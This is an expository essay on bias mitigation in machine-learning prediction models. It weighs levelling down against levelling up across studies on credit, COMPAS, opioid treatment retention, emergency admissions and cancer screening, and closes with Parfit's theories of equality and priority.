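Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured how eight mitigation methods affect each group. They ran each method 20 times on each of 44 tasks, which combined five datasets with four types of model and various choices of sex, race and age. The datasets cover income, reoffending (COMPAS), credit, bank deposits and health care needs. The methods corrected for one characteristic in 32 tasks and for two at once in the other 12.

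A positive prediction in this study is always the one that favours the person, such as good credit. So in the COMPAS tasks, a true positive is a defendant whom the model correctly predicts will not reoffend. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable prediction, and the true positive rate is the share of qualified people who get it.

Across the 256 combinations of a method and a single-characteristic task, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% and fell in 3%. The advantaged group's selection rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. The next table shows how often the changes were large. Each range runs from the method that produced large changes in the fewest tasks to the one that produced them in the most.

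| | Share of the 32 tasks |
|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group: large rise in selection rate | 37.5% to 84.4% |
| Disadvantaged group: large rise in true positive rate | 21.9% to 87.5% |
| Advantaged group: large fall in selection rate | 31.3% to 62.5% |
| Advantaged group: large fall in true positive rate | 25.0% to 62.5% |

"Large" describes how consistent a change was, not how big. A rise counted as large if a random run with the method had a higher rate than a random run without it at least about 71% of the time, so a change of half a percentage point could count if it appeared in nearly every run. The average changes were modest. Reweighing, for example, raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered the advantaged group's from 48.9% to 44.6%.

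Many of the gains look like the effect of a lower threshold. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate also rose significantly in 61% of the combinations. Adjusting decisions to meet equalised odds raised that group's true positive rate by 2.5 points on average, but its false positive rate by 5.7. Chen and colleagues treat these false positives as a benefit, since the person gets the favourable decision. That is doubtful for credit, since a default also harms the borrower. The health care data record who used a lot of care, so someone who needed care but couldn't get it is wrongly counted as unqualified.

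This pattern differs from the general decline that Zietlow and colleagues found in image models. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because their models still made errors on 9% of the training records, so the methods had errors to move between groups. That explanation fits Zietlow's theory. Pfohl and colleagues also found a general decline with models of hospital records, but they measured how well the models ranked patients and how well calibrated the scores were. A model can get worse at both in every group and still select more people from one group.

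### Correcting only the disadvantaged group

Opposite changes in the two groups' results don't prove that one group had to lose for the other to gain, although Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum. Their next experiment suggests that the loss was often unnecessary. They used MirrorFair, a recent method that trains one model on the original data and another on an artificially altered copy, then combines their predictions. They applied it only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else.

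On the 32 single-characteristic tasks, the disadvantaged group's selection rate under this one-sided version was statistically the same as under ordinary MirrorFair in 31 tasks and higher in the other. The advantaged group's selection rate was higher in 19 tasks and lower in one. Accuracy was unchanged in 28 tasks, better in two and worse in two. Where places were unlimited, the advantaged group's losses under ordinary MirrorFair had therefore brought almost no benefit to the disadvantaged group, which makes them levelling down. The two-sided version still scored better on the standard fairness measures, because the gap in selection rates was wider under one-sided correction in 16 tasks and narrower in only one.

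Some of the favourable predictions the advantaged group got back were mistakes, since its false positive rate was higher in 18 tasks. In the COMPAS tasks, a false positive is a person whom the model wrongly predicts will not reoffend. Chen and colleagues note that more favourable predictions about reoffending need no extra resources, but this leaves out the victims of any additional crime.

One-sided correction raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for the two-sided version. Chen and colleagues emphasise the one-point difference, which they consider marginal. But an organisation switching from the original model would have to accommodate the full 3.3-point increase, or 330 more favourable decisions for every 10,000 applicants. If it can't, it must reject 330 of the applicants the corrected model would select. Rejecting applicants from the advantaged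 group brings back the loss that one-sided correction was meant to avoid, while rejecting them from the disadvantaged group cancels some of the gain.

One-sided correction also loses accuracy when it aims for full equality. A cruder version, which lowered the disadvantaged group's threshold until both groups had the same selection rate, was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks.

### Who gets help to stay in opioid treatment

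Many people who take methadone or a similar medication for opioid addiction leave treatment early, which raises their risk of relapse and overdose. Clinics can't offer everyone extra counselling, reminders or transport, so they might use a model to decide who needs them most. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, trained such models on 366,825 American outpatient treatment records from 2015 to 2019, 54% of which were for patients who had left early.

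They then tried reweighing, training with a constraint on the gap, and separate thresholds for each group. The table shows the results by race for the type of model with the highest AUROC (0.69).

| | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mitigation | 30.1% | 56.9% | 55.6% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
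| Reweighing | 33.7% | 36.9% | 59.5% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Constrained training | 49.9% | 54.2% | 74.9% | 76.3% | 63.4% |
| Separate thresholds | 37.1% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 61.7% | 62.4% |

Each method closed most of the gap, and accuracy hardly changed. Wang and colleagues stress the disadvantage to White patients, whose false positive rate rose with every method. But flagged patients in this setting get help, so Black patients may be the ones left worse off. Reweighing lowered their false positive rate by 20 percentage points and their sensitivity by 18.

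If these rates applied to all the patients in the data, reweighing would give White patients about 11,700 more flags and Black patients about 10,900 fewer. The model would identify about 6,400 more White patients who leave early and 6,300 fewer Black patients who do. Although the number of flags was not capped, the result is close to a direct transfer from Black patients to White patients. It takes support away from Black patients, who have the higher dropout rate (60%, against 53% for White patients).

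The error rates that Wang and colleagues report don't establish their claim that the original model overestimated Black patients' risk of leaving. Combined with the dropout rates, these error rates imply that about 68% of flagged patients in each group left early. The COMPAS dispute involved the same pattern of equal positive predictive values (PPVs) and unequal error rates. After reweighing, the PPV would be about 71% for Black patients and 67% for White patients, which suggests that Black patients now had to be at higher risk to get the same help.

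Constrained training, by contrast, raised White patients' sensitivity by 19 points and lowered Black patients' by only two, leaving both groups close to Black patients' original level. It did so by flagging about 64% of all patients instead of 48%. A clinic that could support only 48% of patients would have to withdraw many of those flags.

The same method can also have different effects on another type of model. Applying separate thresholds to a neural network raised the false positive rate from 57% to 67% for Black patients and from 29% to about 47% for White patients, leaving a 20-point gap.

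### Gaps on characteristics nobody corrected

The results so far mostly compare groups defined by one characteristic, but correcting for that characteristic can widen a gap on another. For example, a programme might select people from four subgroups of 100.

| | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected before | 30 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Selected after | 55 | 25 | 40 | 40 |

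The programme initially selects 25% of Black people and 40% of White people. To close that gap, it adds the 30 Black people nearest the threshold, 25 of whom are men. The selection rate is now 40% for both races, but the gap between men and women has grown from 5 points to 15. Black women are still 15 points behind White women, which a comparison by race alone would not show.

Checking race and sex separately isn't enough either. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which a model selects only Black men and White women, and selects all of them. If the four subgroups are the same size, the model selects half of the people of each sex and half of the people of each race. It passes both checks even though it selects no Black women. The researchers also found such hidden gaps when they applied standard methods to real data.

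In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 11 bias mitigation methods on five datasets, including COMPAS and two on health care use, each with two characteristics such as sex and race. When a method corrected for one characteristic, the gap on the other widened in 57.5% of cases on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. A method with no systematic effect on the second characteristic would widen that gap about half the time by chance, so better evidence than the average is that the gap widened significantly, with a large effect size, in 29.1% of cases.

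Correcting for both characteristics at once lowered accuracy about as much as correcting for one. But it lowered the F1 score, which combines precision (PPV) and sensitivity, about twice as much. Accuracy can hide such a loss when few people have the outcome. In one of the health datasets, 17% of people were heavy users of care, so a model that predicted no heavy use for anyone would be 83% accurate.

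Which subgroups lose from a joint correction depends on the method. In the 12 tasks of the 2025 study that involved two characteristics, Chen and colleagues ranked four subgroups by how often their members had the favourable outcome. The lowest-ranked subgroup's selection rate rose in 68% of the combinations of method and task and fell in 5%. The highest-ranked subgroup's rate fell in 49% and rose in 18%. The second-highest subgroup's rate rose in 23 of the 84 combinations and fell in 25. Corrections can also help combined subgroups. In the opioid study, the three methods narrowed the gaps between subgroups defined by race together with age or ethnicity.

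A model cannot have equal error rates across every possible subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, the people it gets wrong are themselves a subgroup, with an error rate of 100%. Developers can consider only combinations of recorded characteristics, but ten yes-or-no characteristics already produce 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching a large family of subgroups for unfairness is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods often manage it in practice. On crime data with 18 protected characteristics, their algorithm roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups while keeping the model useful.

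### When the groups miss the cause

Developers usually correct for the characteristic on which they noticed the gap. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) show why this can fail. They arranged chest X-rays so that a pacemaker was a misleading clue to fluid around the lungs. In the training data, most patients with fluid had a pacemaker and most patients without fluid had none. This pattern held for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other, but for only half of the patients in the test data. They built similar misleading clues into datasets of handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments.

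A model that relies on the pacemaker will perform differently for men and women, and balancing the data by sex doesn't fix this. The data already had equal numbers of men and women, so after balancing, the pacemaker still predicts fluid correctly for 87.5% of patients and the model learns the same shortcut. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and fluid lowers that figure to 50%, so the shortcut stops working.

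The next table averages two methods over the four datasets, with the X-ray names standing in for the equivalent groups elsewhere.

| Groups used for mitigation | Accuracy for the worse-served sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Pacemaker and fluid | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pacemaker, fluid and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

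Grouping by sex worked about as well as grouping people at random. Groups that captured the shortcut narrowed the gap between the sexes the most. The small differences between the first three rows could be noise, but across four methods and four datasets, grouping by sex or its equivalent gave a lower overall AUROC than no mitigation in 10 of 16 experiments. Most of the average gap comes from the handwritten digits, where it was 19 points, compared with 5 for the X-rays.

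Alloula and colleagues modelled the experiment on a real case. A chest X-ray model worked better for one sex, and balancing the data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the model relied on chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which were not equally common in men and women. When they balanced the test images for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

A hospital will rarely know the cause this precisely. The experiments also cover only misleading clues, and a gap due to label bias or too few records might respond differently. Still, the experiments may help explain why the comparisons of medical imaging methods found so little benefit. Splitting groups more finely did no significant harm in these tests, so developers who are unsure of the cause have some reason to include more characteristics.

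### Combined characteristics in the emergency department

Combining characteristics worked well in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025), which predicted which patients would be admitted, using 160,016 visits to an adult emergency department and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital, both in Boston. One of its methods improves calibration after training by finding subgroups and score ranges where predicted and observed admissions differ, shifting those scores, and repeating until the differences are small. The table gives the average calibration error across subgroups such as Black women and Asian men.

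| | No correction | Race, ethnicity and sex corrected separately | Combined subgroups corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Children | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

Correcting for combined subgroups reduced the error by 22% for adults and 28% for children, compared with 11% and 23% when correcting for each characteristic separately. For Black women in the adult department, the error was 0.102 with separate corrections and 0.089 with combined ones.

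This is consistent with the X-ray experiments because the calibration method measures and corrects the error in each subgroup directly, without needing to identify its cause. Demographic group was also closely related to the outcome, since doctors had admitted 39% of White adults and 14% of Black adults. But if those decisions were biased, better calibration would reproduce the bias.

A second method aimed to reduce missed admissions. With combined subgroups, the average false negative rate fell from 14.2% to 12.5% for adults and from 10.8% to 10.2% for children. The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original for both methods, but at the children's hospital the second method reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.67 to 0.64. The loss was mostly at very high thresholds, where the model flags few patients.

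The smallest subgroups are the hardest to judge. American Indian or Alaska Native men accounted for about 0.1% of adult visits, or roughly 160, and the researchers tested on only half the data. The calibration error for these men was 0.119 with separate corrections and 0.097 with combined ones, but the 95% interval for the second figure is 0.033 to 0.159. Lett and colleagues left out any smaller subgroups, and each added characteristic would push more subgroups below the size limit.

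Calibration can improve for one subgroup without getting worse for another. But hospital beds are limited, so if a hospital used the corrected scores to decide who gets a bed first, patients whose scores rose would move ahead of others.

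## Methods that try to help the worst-served group without harming others

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies a definition from economics, under which a prediction model is Pareto optimal if any improvement for one group requires worse results for another. If a model isn't Pareto optimal, at least one group can gain without harm to the others. Levelling down moves a model further from Pareto optimality. The main alternatives to equalising error rates try to reach Pareto optimality and then favour the worst-served group. Better data or extra places can also allow gains that no existing model could achieve.

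### A minimum for every group

Instead of equal rates across groups, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach a set sensitivity, selection rate or precision. The software then finds the most accurate decisions that meet this requirement. Their hypothetical cancer system, with the numbers used earlier, found 60% of cancers in Black patients and 80% in White patients. With a minimum of 70%, the software would also flag the 25 Black patients at 40% risk and change nothing else. Removing flags from White patients would lower accuracy without bringing any group closer to the minimum.

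A minimum of 80% would also close the gap, but the software would have to flag another 100 Black patients at 10% risk, and wrong decisions would rise by 85 instead of 5. Levelling up, or improving results for the worse-served group without worsening them for anyone else, tends to reduce accuracy more than levelling down does.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern in census data on income, where they adjusted the thresholds for men and women separately. The standard method, which requires equal selection rates, raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. When they instead set a minimum rate and gradually increased it, the women's rate rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. This method usually gave up more accuracy than the standard one to reach a given level of equality. But a partial version, which raised the women's rate only as far as the standard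 method did and left the men's unchanged, kept more accuracy than the standard method. The one-sided correction that Chen and colleagues tested works on a similar principle. Mittelstadt and colleagues measured the trade-offs on the same data they used to set the thresholds, so results for new people would follow these patterns less closely.

Setting a minimum sensitivity for each group cannot protect the better-served group when the number of places is fixed. In the screening programme with 700 places, requiring a sensitivity of at least 60% in both groups would move 180 places from group A to group B. Both groups would end up at exactly 60%, with the same loss of 36 cases as when equal sensitivity is required.

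Adding 180 scan places would avoid the loss to group A and find 18 more cases in group B, or one for every ten extra scans. If finding a case is worth the burden of only four scans, group B would be worse off. A minimum sensitivity requirement does not account for the extra false positives.

### Minimising the worst group's error

Minimax training doesn't need anyone to choose a minimum in advance. It looks for the model h that makes the highest group error as low as possible:

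minimise over h: the largest of error₁(h), error₂(h), …, errorₖ(h)

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, reduce the worst-served group's error in rounds. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the population. In each round, the software trains a model and then increases every group's weight, with larger increases for groups with higher errors. After many rounds, it makes each decision with a model drawn at random from all those it has trained. The method requires data on people's groups during training but not afterwards. The groups can overlap, so it can protect women, Black people and Black women at the same time.

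Minimax training produces a model that is at least as good for every group as any model of the same type with equal errors. Suppose a model exists with an error of 20% in every group. The highest group error under minimax training can't be above 20%, because training could have produced that model, so no group is worse off than with the equal-error model.

Using the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and sex, Diana and colleagues compared minimax training with a standard method for equalising errors. Minimax training gave group error rates between about 29.5% and 32.5%, while the equalising method gave every group a rate of 38% to 39%, which was worse for everybody. They point out that errors can also be equalised by starting with the minimax model and deliberately adding mistakes for the better-served groups, which here would give every group a rate of 32.5%. Doing this would be pointless,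 but it shows that about six percentage points of the error came from the particular method of equalising. The comparison used the training data, so it is weak evidence of how either method would perform on new defendants.

A model can improve on an equal-error model and still harm some groups. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, also require the chosen model to be Pareto optimal, which they call "no unnecessary harm". But their method can make some groups much worse off than ordinary training does, as long as the worst-served group gains.

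They tested it by predicting deaths from notes about intensive care patients in Boston. They divided patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died, because the ordinary model did badly on those who died. The minimax model raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 19.0% to 72.6%, but lowered overall accuracy from 89.5% to 76.2%. Their results for each group imply that the ordinary model correctly predicted about 22% of deaths and 98% of survivals, while the minimax model got about three quarters of each right. For every 1,000 patients, the minimax model would correctly predict roughly 60 more deaths and raise roughly 190 more false alarms. Much of this resembles the effect of lowering the ordinary model's threshold for predicting death.

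In another test, the groups were seven types of skin lesion. Accuracy for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, rose from 44% to 68%, but accuracy for ordinary moles, which made up two thirds of the images, fell from 94% to 64%. Many doctors would accept some loss of accuracy on moles to catch more melanomas. Minimax training would make the same trade even if the rare lesion were harmless, because it depends only on the size of each group's error and not on how the error affects the patient.

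The strict version can also raise one group's error a lot to lower another's slightly. Suppose the lowest possible error is 30% in group A, where the outcome is hard to predict, and 10% in group B. Minimax training would let group B's error rise from 10% to 29% if that brought group A's down from 30.5% to 30%. Diana and colleagues therefore offer a relaxed version, which minimises overall error while keeping every group's error at or below a chosen limit. A limit of 30.5% would prevent this exchange, but somebody has to choose the limit, as with a minimum rate.

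The worst-served group may not be the one people expect. On census income data, a model trained the ordinary way classified 92% of women and 80.5% of men correctly, so minimax training prioritised men. Fewer women in the data have high incomes, which makes their incomes easier to predict. Minimax training would not help a campaigner who is worried about how rarely the model selects women.

Martinez and colleagues assume that the recorded outcomes are free of discrimination. Minimax training also depends on reliable estimates of each group's error, and Diana and colleagues show that the size of the smallest group limits how well results carry over to new people. Image models make few errors on their training data, so weighting groups by their error has little effect. This may be why such methods did no better than simple balancing in the chest X-ray comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

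### Recalibrating each group

If a model's scores are systematically too low for one group, they can be corrected, usually with Platt scaling. This converts each score to log-odds, multiplies it by one number, adds another and converts the result back, using a separate pair of numbers for each group. Suppose 30% of the people in a group who score 20% turn out to have a disease. Adding 0.54 to the log-odds raises a score of 20% to 30% and a score of 50% to 63%. People in the group stay in the same order as long as the multiplier is positive.

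Recalibration makes a single threshold mean the same risk in every group. Because of infra-marginality, it does not make error rates equal.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) compared recalibration with separate thresholds on synthetic patients. They simulated 16 diseases three times each and made some of the model's inputs misleadingly high for disadvantaged patients. They measured the gap in error rates between patients with different types of health insurance, using the gap in sensitivity or in false positive rates, whichever was larger.

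| | Original model | Recalibration within groups | Recalibration, then separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in error rates | 51 points | 52 points | 22 points |
| Runs in which the gap narrowed | – | 19 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Runs in which calibration improved | – | 33 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.799 |

Recalibration widened the gap in 28 runs and left it unchanged in one, although it did what it is designed to do in about two thirds of the runs. A hospital therefore can't assume that better calibration will bring error rates closer together, or that closer error rates mean the scores are right.

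Roy and colleagues report that using separate thresholds did not lower AUROC. Changing a threshold cannot affect AUROC, because it changes the decisions but not how the scores rank people. Even if a hospital lowered its threshold to zero and flagged every healthy patient, the AUROC would stay at 0.799. The drawbacks appear in false positives, missed cases and accuracy. Roy and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall to 96% of its original level, so a model that had been right 80% of the time could make up to 32 more mistakes per 1,000 patients. All of these figures describe simulated patients, and the improvement could be much larger or smaller in a real hospital.

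Correcting everyone's scores in the same way can leave groups further apart. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026) used records of 8.9 million admissions to predict which older patients in Ontario would remain in hospital after they no longer needed acute care. The raw scores were much too high, and a single recalibration for all patients cut the average calibration error from 0.323 to 0.138. But the ratio of calibration errors between groups moved further from 1.

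The ratio between two groups' errors can rise even when both groups' errors fall. If the errors fell from 0.30 and 0.33 to 0.10 and 0.13, the ratio would rise from 1.1 to 1.3, while the difference would stay at 0.03. The overall error more than halved in Ontario, so the larger ratios alone are not evidence that the recalibration harmed anyone.

Ghazalbash and colleagues then recalibrated separately for different groups. Splitting patients by how unstable housing was in their area worked best. It brought the ratio between women and men to 0.975, but the ratios for rural and urban patients and for the housing groups stayed between 1.21 and 1.36. Splitting by sex made women and men nearly equal but did less for the housing groups. AUROC within each group barely changed whichever way they split the patients, so it would not have helped them choose between the splits.

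### Counting benefits and harms in each group

Net benefit, used earlier to assess ADNEX, can also show whether a change is worth having for the group it is supposed to help. For n people and a threshold t, the formula is:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. In the 700-place screening example, finding a case is worth four scans, so t is 25% and each false positive offsets a third of a true positive. With a single threshold, group A has 210 true positives and 290 false positives per 1,000 people, for a net benefit of 0.210 − 0.290/3, or 0.113. Group B has 75 true positives and 125 false positives per 1,000, for a net benefit of 0.033.

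It would be a mistake to conclude that the programme treats group A better. Group A has more disease, so it has more to gain from screening and more to lose without it. If nobody got a scan, both groups would have a net benefit of zero, although group A would have many more untreated patients. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct for this by adding the share of the group without the disease:

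subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × NB

Here λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment prevents. A group in which everyone has the disease and nobody gets treatment scores 0, and a group with no disease and no false positives scores 1. The table uses an assumed λ of 0.5.

| | NB, group A | NB, group B | Subgroup NB, group A | Subgroup NB, group B | Gap in subgroup NB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
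| Nobody screened | 0 | 0 | 0.740 | 0.845 | 0.105 |
| One threshold | 0.113 | 0.033 | 0.797 | 0.862 | 0.065 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.105 | 0.009 | 0.793 | 0.850 | 0.057 |

Screening with one threshold helps both groups and narrows the gap in health between them. Equalising the false positive rates narrows the gap further, but only by making both groups worse off. Judging methods only by the gap in subgroup net benefit can therefore also favour levelling down. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend raising net benefit for the group where it is lowest.

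They tried this with two models built on British data. The first chose people for a diabetes prevention programme. Each group was scored per 10,000 people, with 10,000 meaning no burden from the disease. Without the programme, White people scored 9,801 and Asian people 9,380. A model that included ethnicity raised these scores to 9,808 and 9,435, so both groups gained and the gap narrowed by 48. With a model that left out ethnicity, Asian people's score was 32 lower, which removed more than half of their gain. Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but it did so by harming both groups.

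The second model chose people for lung cancer scans. When there were enough scans for everyone above the recommended threshold (about 5% of people), there was no trade-off between the total benefit and the benefit to the most deprived fifth of the population, because each group could have the threshold that was best for it. The two goals conflicted when only 3% of people could have a scan. Giving the most deprived fifth as much priority as possible raised their score by 4.2 and lowered the overall average by 0.8, so everyone else lost about 2 on average. Many health services would consider this transfer worthwhile because the overall loss is so small.

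The method needs a value for λ and an agreed threshold, both of which may differ between groups. It also relies on the recorded outcome being correct.

### More data, better measurements and better labels

All these methods work with the information the model already has. Adding more information can improve results for one group without worsening them for another, but how much it helps depends on the cause of the error.

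In the earlier example of patients at 30% risk, variance between training samples accounted for only 0.01 of an expected squared error of 0.2225. If variance falls in proportion to the number of records, four times as many records would reduce the total error by about 3%, to 0.215. The improvement would be much larger in a group with so few records that variance made up most of the error. Records that are more relevant can also help a great deal, as they did when Naderalvojoud and colleagues retrained their opioid model on veterans' data, though a gap between groups remained.

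Hospitals also need data to tell whether a remedy has worked. Roy and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 5-point gap in error rates takes about 8,000 people in each group. If a group makes up 2% of patients, that requires records from about 400,000 patients. In their own tests, half of the subgroups had about 300 people or fewer. An audit of groups that small can easily miss a serious gap.

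New measurements can reduce error that more records cannot. In the Brazilian study of cancer patients, for example, adding cystatin C to kidney testing more than halved the share of badly wrong estimates, without using race. Martinez and colleagues show that the conflict between groups disappears if the inputs capture everything about group membership that matters for the outcome. A single model can then give every group its lowest possible error, although that minimum may still be higher in one group than in another.

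Sometimes the error comes from the measuring instrument. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Roy and colleagues cite research at two large American hospitals that found the device missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Recalibrating a risk model could correct the average error in its scores for Black patients, but it could not identify which of them had a misleading reading. A more accurate oximeter could identify those patients, and would also improve every other decision that relies on the device.

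Better labels can matter even more than additional data, because more data only helps a model predict the outcome it was trained on, even if that outcome is the wrong one. In the simulation based on the commercial tool that predicted health costs, choosing patients near the cut-off by how ill they were instead of by predicted cost more than doubled the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help.

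Choosing between these remedies requires knowing the cause, which automatic checks can misidentify. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic test to distinguish misleading inputs from bad labels. It was right in all 144 cases where they directed it to the right inputs and the data had at most one fault. When they directed it to the wrong inputs, it missed the true cause in all 48 runs and reported no material problem in 36 of them. When both faults were present, it identified only one. A hospital that relied on such a test could spend years collecting better labels when the fault was in the inputs.

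### Bowel cancer and the supply of colonoscopies

Bowel cancer screening shows how factors outside the model can limit levelling up. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures blood in a stool sample, and people whose result is above a threshold are offered a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In 2025 England used the same threshold for everyone, 120 micrograms of blood per gram of stool. Women with bowel cancer tend to have less blood in their samples than men with the disease, so a shared threshold misses a larger share of cancers in women.

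Sweden uses a threshold of 40 for women and 80 for men. This has made the shares of cancers found in women and men more similar, but more colonoscopies find nothing. The extra colonoscopies carry little danger. In a trial with about 12,000 colonoscopies, no patient suffered a perforated bowel or died within 30 days. The greater difficulty is finding the staff, rooms and equipment for the extra colonoscopies.

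Suppose a lower threshold for women leads to 1,000 more colonoscopies and finds 20 more cancers. A service with spare capacity can decide whether 50 examinations per cancer are worthwhile, but one without it has to take the examinations from other patients. If the service raises the threshold for men, and the 1,000 who lose their places have a 4% risk of cancer, it misses 40 cancers in men to find 20 in women. If those men have a 1% risk, it misses only 10, and the change saves lives overall.

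The best thresholds depend on the cancer risk of people with readings near them. If a woman with a reading of 40 is as likely to have cancer as a man with a reading of 80, thresholds of 40 and 80 apply the same standard of risk to both. Sex-specific thresholds would then correct for a test that reads differently in women, and even a service short of colonoscopies would have good reason to use them. If the woman's risk is lower, equal detection requires more colonoscopies per cancer found. A service can't tell from sensitivity alone whether the risks are equal.

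### Levelling up when a flag does harm

In medicine, levelling up usually means flagging more people in the worse-served group, whereas in a court that jails the people it flags, it means wrongly flagging fewer people in that group. Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar distinction for police facial recognition, where a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest and the remedy is higher precision or specificity.

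In Broward County, capping the false positive rate at 23%, the rate COMPAS had for white defendants, would spare about 380 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest from being flagged, without changing any white defendant's score or flag. But raising the threshold for Black defendants would also release some who were later arrested again. Any additional crime would harm its victims, whereas in the hospital case the cost would fall on the hospital's budget.

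Capping every group's error rate at a very low level removes most of a tool's usefulness. Diana and colleagues found that capping the false positive rate at 5% in every group on the COMPAS data gave an overall error rate of 39%. Flagging nobody gave an error rate of 44%, the share of defendants who were arrested again. These figures imply that the capped model missed more than 80% of the people who were later arrested.

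Changing what happens to flagged people avoids part of this conflict. If a high score leads to an offer of treatment, housing or help getting to court, a false positive may waste a place but doesn't put a harmless person in jail. More flags can then benefit the worse-served group, as they do in screening. The Kansas mental health programme that Rodolfa and colleagues studied used predictions this way.

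It had only 500 places, a limit much like the one on colonoscopies. Support may also prevent less crime in the short term than detention does, especially among the most dangerous defendants, which would mean a lower λ in the formula for subgroup net benefit. If the support doesn't help the people who receive it, λ is zero, and extra flags only use up places.

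## The ethical choices that remain

Once a hospital or court has stopped making changes that help nobody, any further step towards equality leaves somebody worse off. It must then decide how much total benefit to give up for a more equal distribution, and who should bear the loss. It can use statistics to describe the options, but not to choose between them. A scheme that pays for rides to court is a clear example of this choice because its effects are easy to count.

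### A ride to court

When someone in the United States misses a court date, the judge usually issues a warrant for their arrest, which can lead to days or weeks in jail. Many people miss court because they have no way to get there. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city where 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents have court dates. The city has $10,000 for ride vouchers, and rides cost $5 a mile. The simulation assumes that everyone with a voucher gets to court and that each person's probability of appearing without one is known. As in Boston, Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more.

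If the city distributes vouchers to get as many people to court as possible, it gains 730 extra appearances, and about 30% of the vouchers go to Black residents. If it gives Black residents half of the vouchers, it gains 710. Each figure is the most the city can gain with that split, so neither option wastes money.

The changes within each group are larger than the overall difference of 20. The table assumes that a voucher is equally likely to produce an extra appearance in either group. The middle row is an estimate, based on the earlier point that going halfway towards equality loses about a quarter as much as going all the way.

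| Vouchers for Black residents | Extra appearances, Black residents | Extra appearances, White residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 219 | 511 | 730 |
| 40% | 290 | 435 | 725 |
| 50% | 355 | 355 | 710 |

Moving from 30% to 50% gets 136 more Black residents to court and 156 fewer White residents.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, express preferences about such trade-offs as a formula:

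utility = average value of outcomes − sum over groups of λ × |average spending on the group − average spending overall|

Here λ is the importance given to equal spending. If it is zero, the best policy is the one with the most valuable outcomes. One suggested way to set λ is to show decision-makers a series of options and find the value that best fits their choices, so that λ reflects a moral judgment people have already made.

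They also applied the idea to 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, where Vietnamese clients tend to live far from the courthouse. With a budget of about $80,000, a policy designed only to maximise court appearances would spend $7.40 per White client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

### What each theory of distribution recommends

Maximising total benefit does not necessarily mean choosing the 730 appearances, because the real benefit is staying out of jail, and a missed court date is more dangerous for some people than for others. One version of the formula gives extra weight to people who often encounter the police, since an open warrant is more likely to put them in jail. If an appearance by a Black resident prevented about 15% more harm than one by a White resident, the best split on the table's figures would be about 40%. If it prevented a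 third more, the best split would be about 50%, so a city could choose equal shares for the total benefit alone, without valuing equality.

Parfit's 1991 philosophy lecture *Equality or Priority?* uses "egalitarians" for people who think it is bad in itself if some are worse off than others. It compares three populations. In the first, everyone has a well-being of 150. In the second, half the people are at 199 and half at 200. In the third, half are at 101 and half at 200. A person who valued only equality would rank the first population highest, and a person who valued only total benefit would rank it lowest. Most egalitarians value both and would put it in the middle. They would give up half a point of average well-being to remove a gap of 99 points, but not 49.5 points to remove a gap of one.

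Egalitarians of this kind could well accept 20 fewer appearances in exchange for an equal split of the vouchers. They would still have to decide what to equalise. Equal spending would buy fewer rides for Black residents, because each of their rides costs more. Equal numbers of rides would not make the two groups equally well off if one was poorer to begin with.

Parfit's alternative is the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. This differs from valuing equality because it doesn't compare people with each other. Parfit's analogy is that people at high altitudes find it hard to breathe, and would even if nobody lived lower down.

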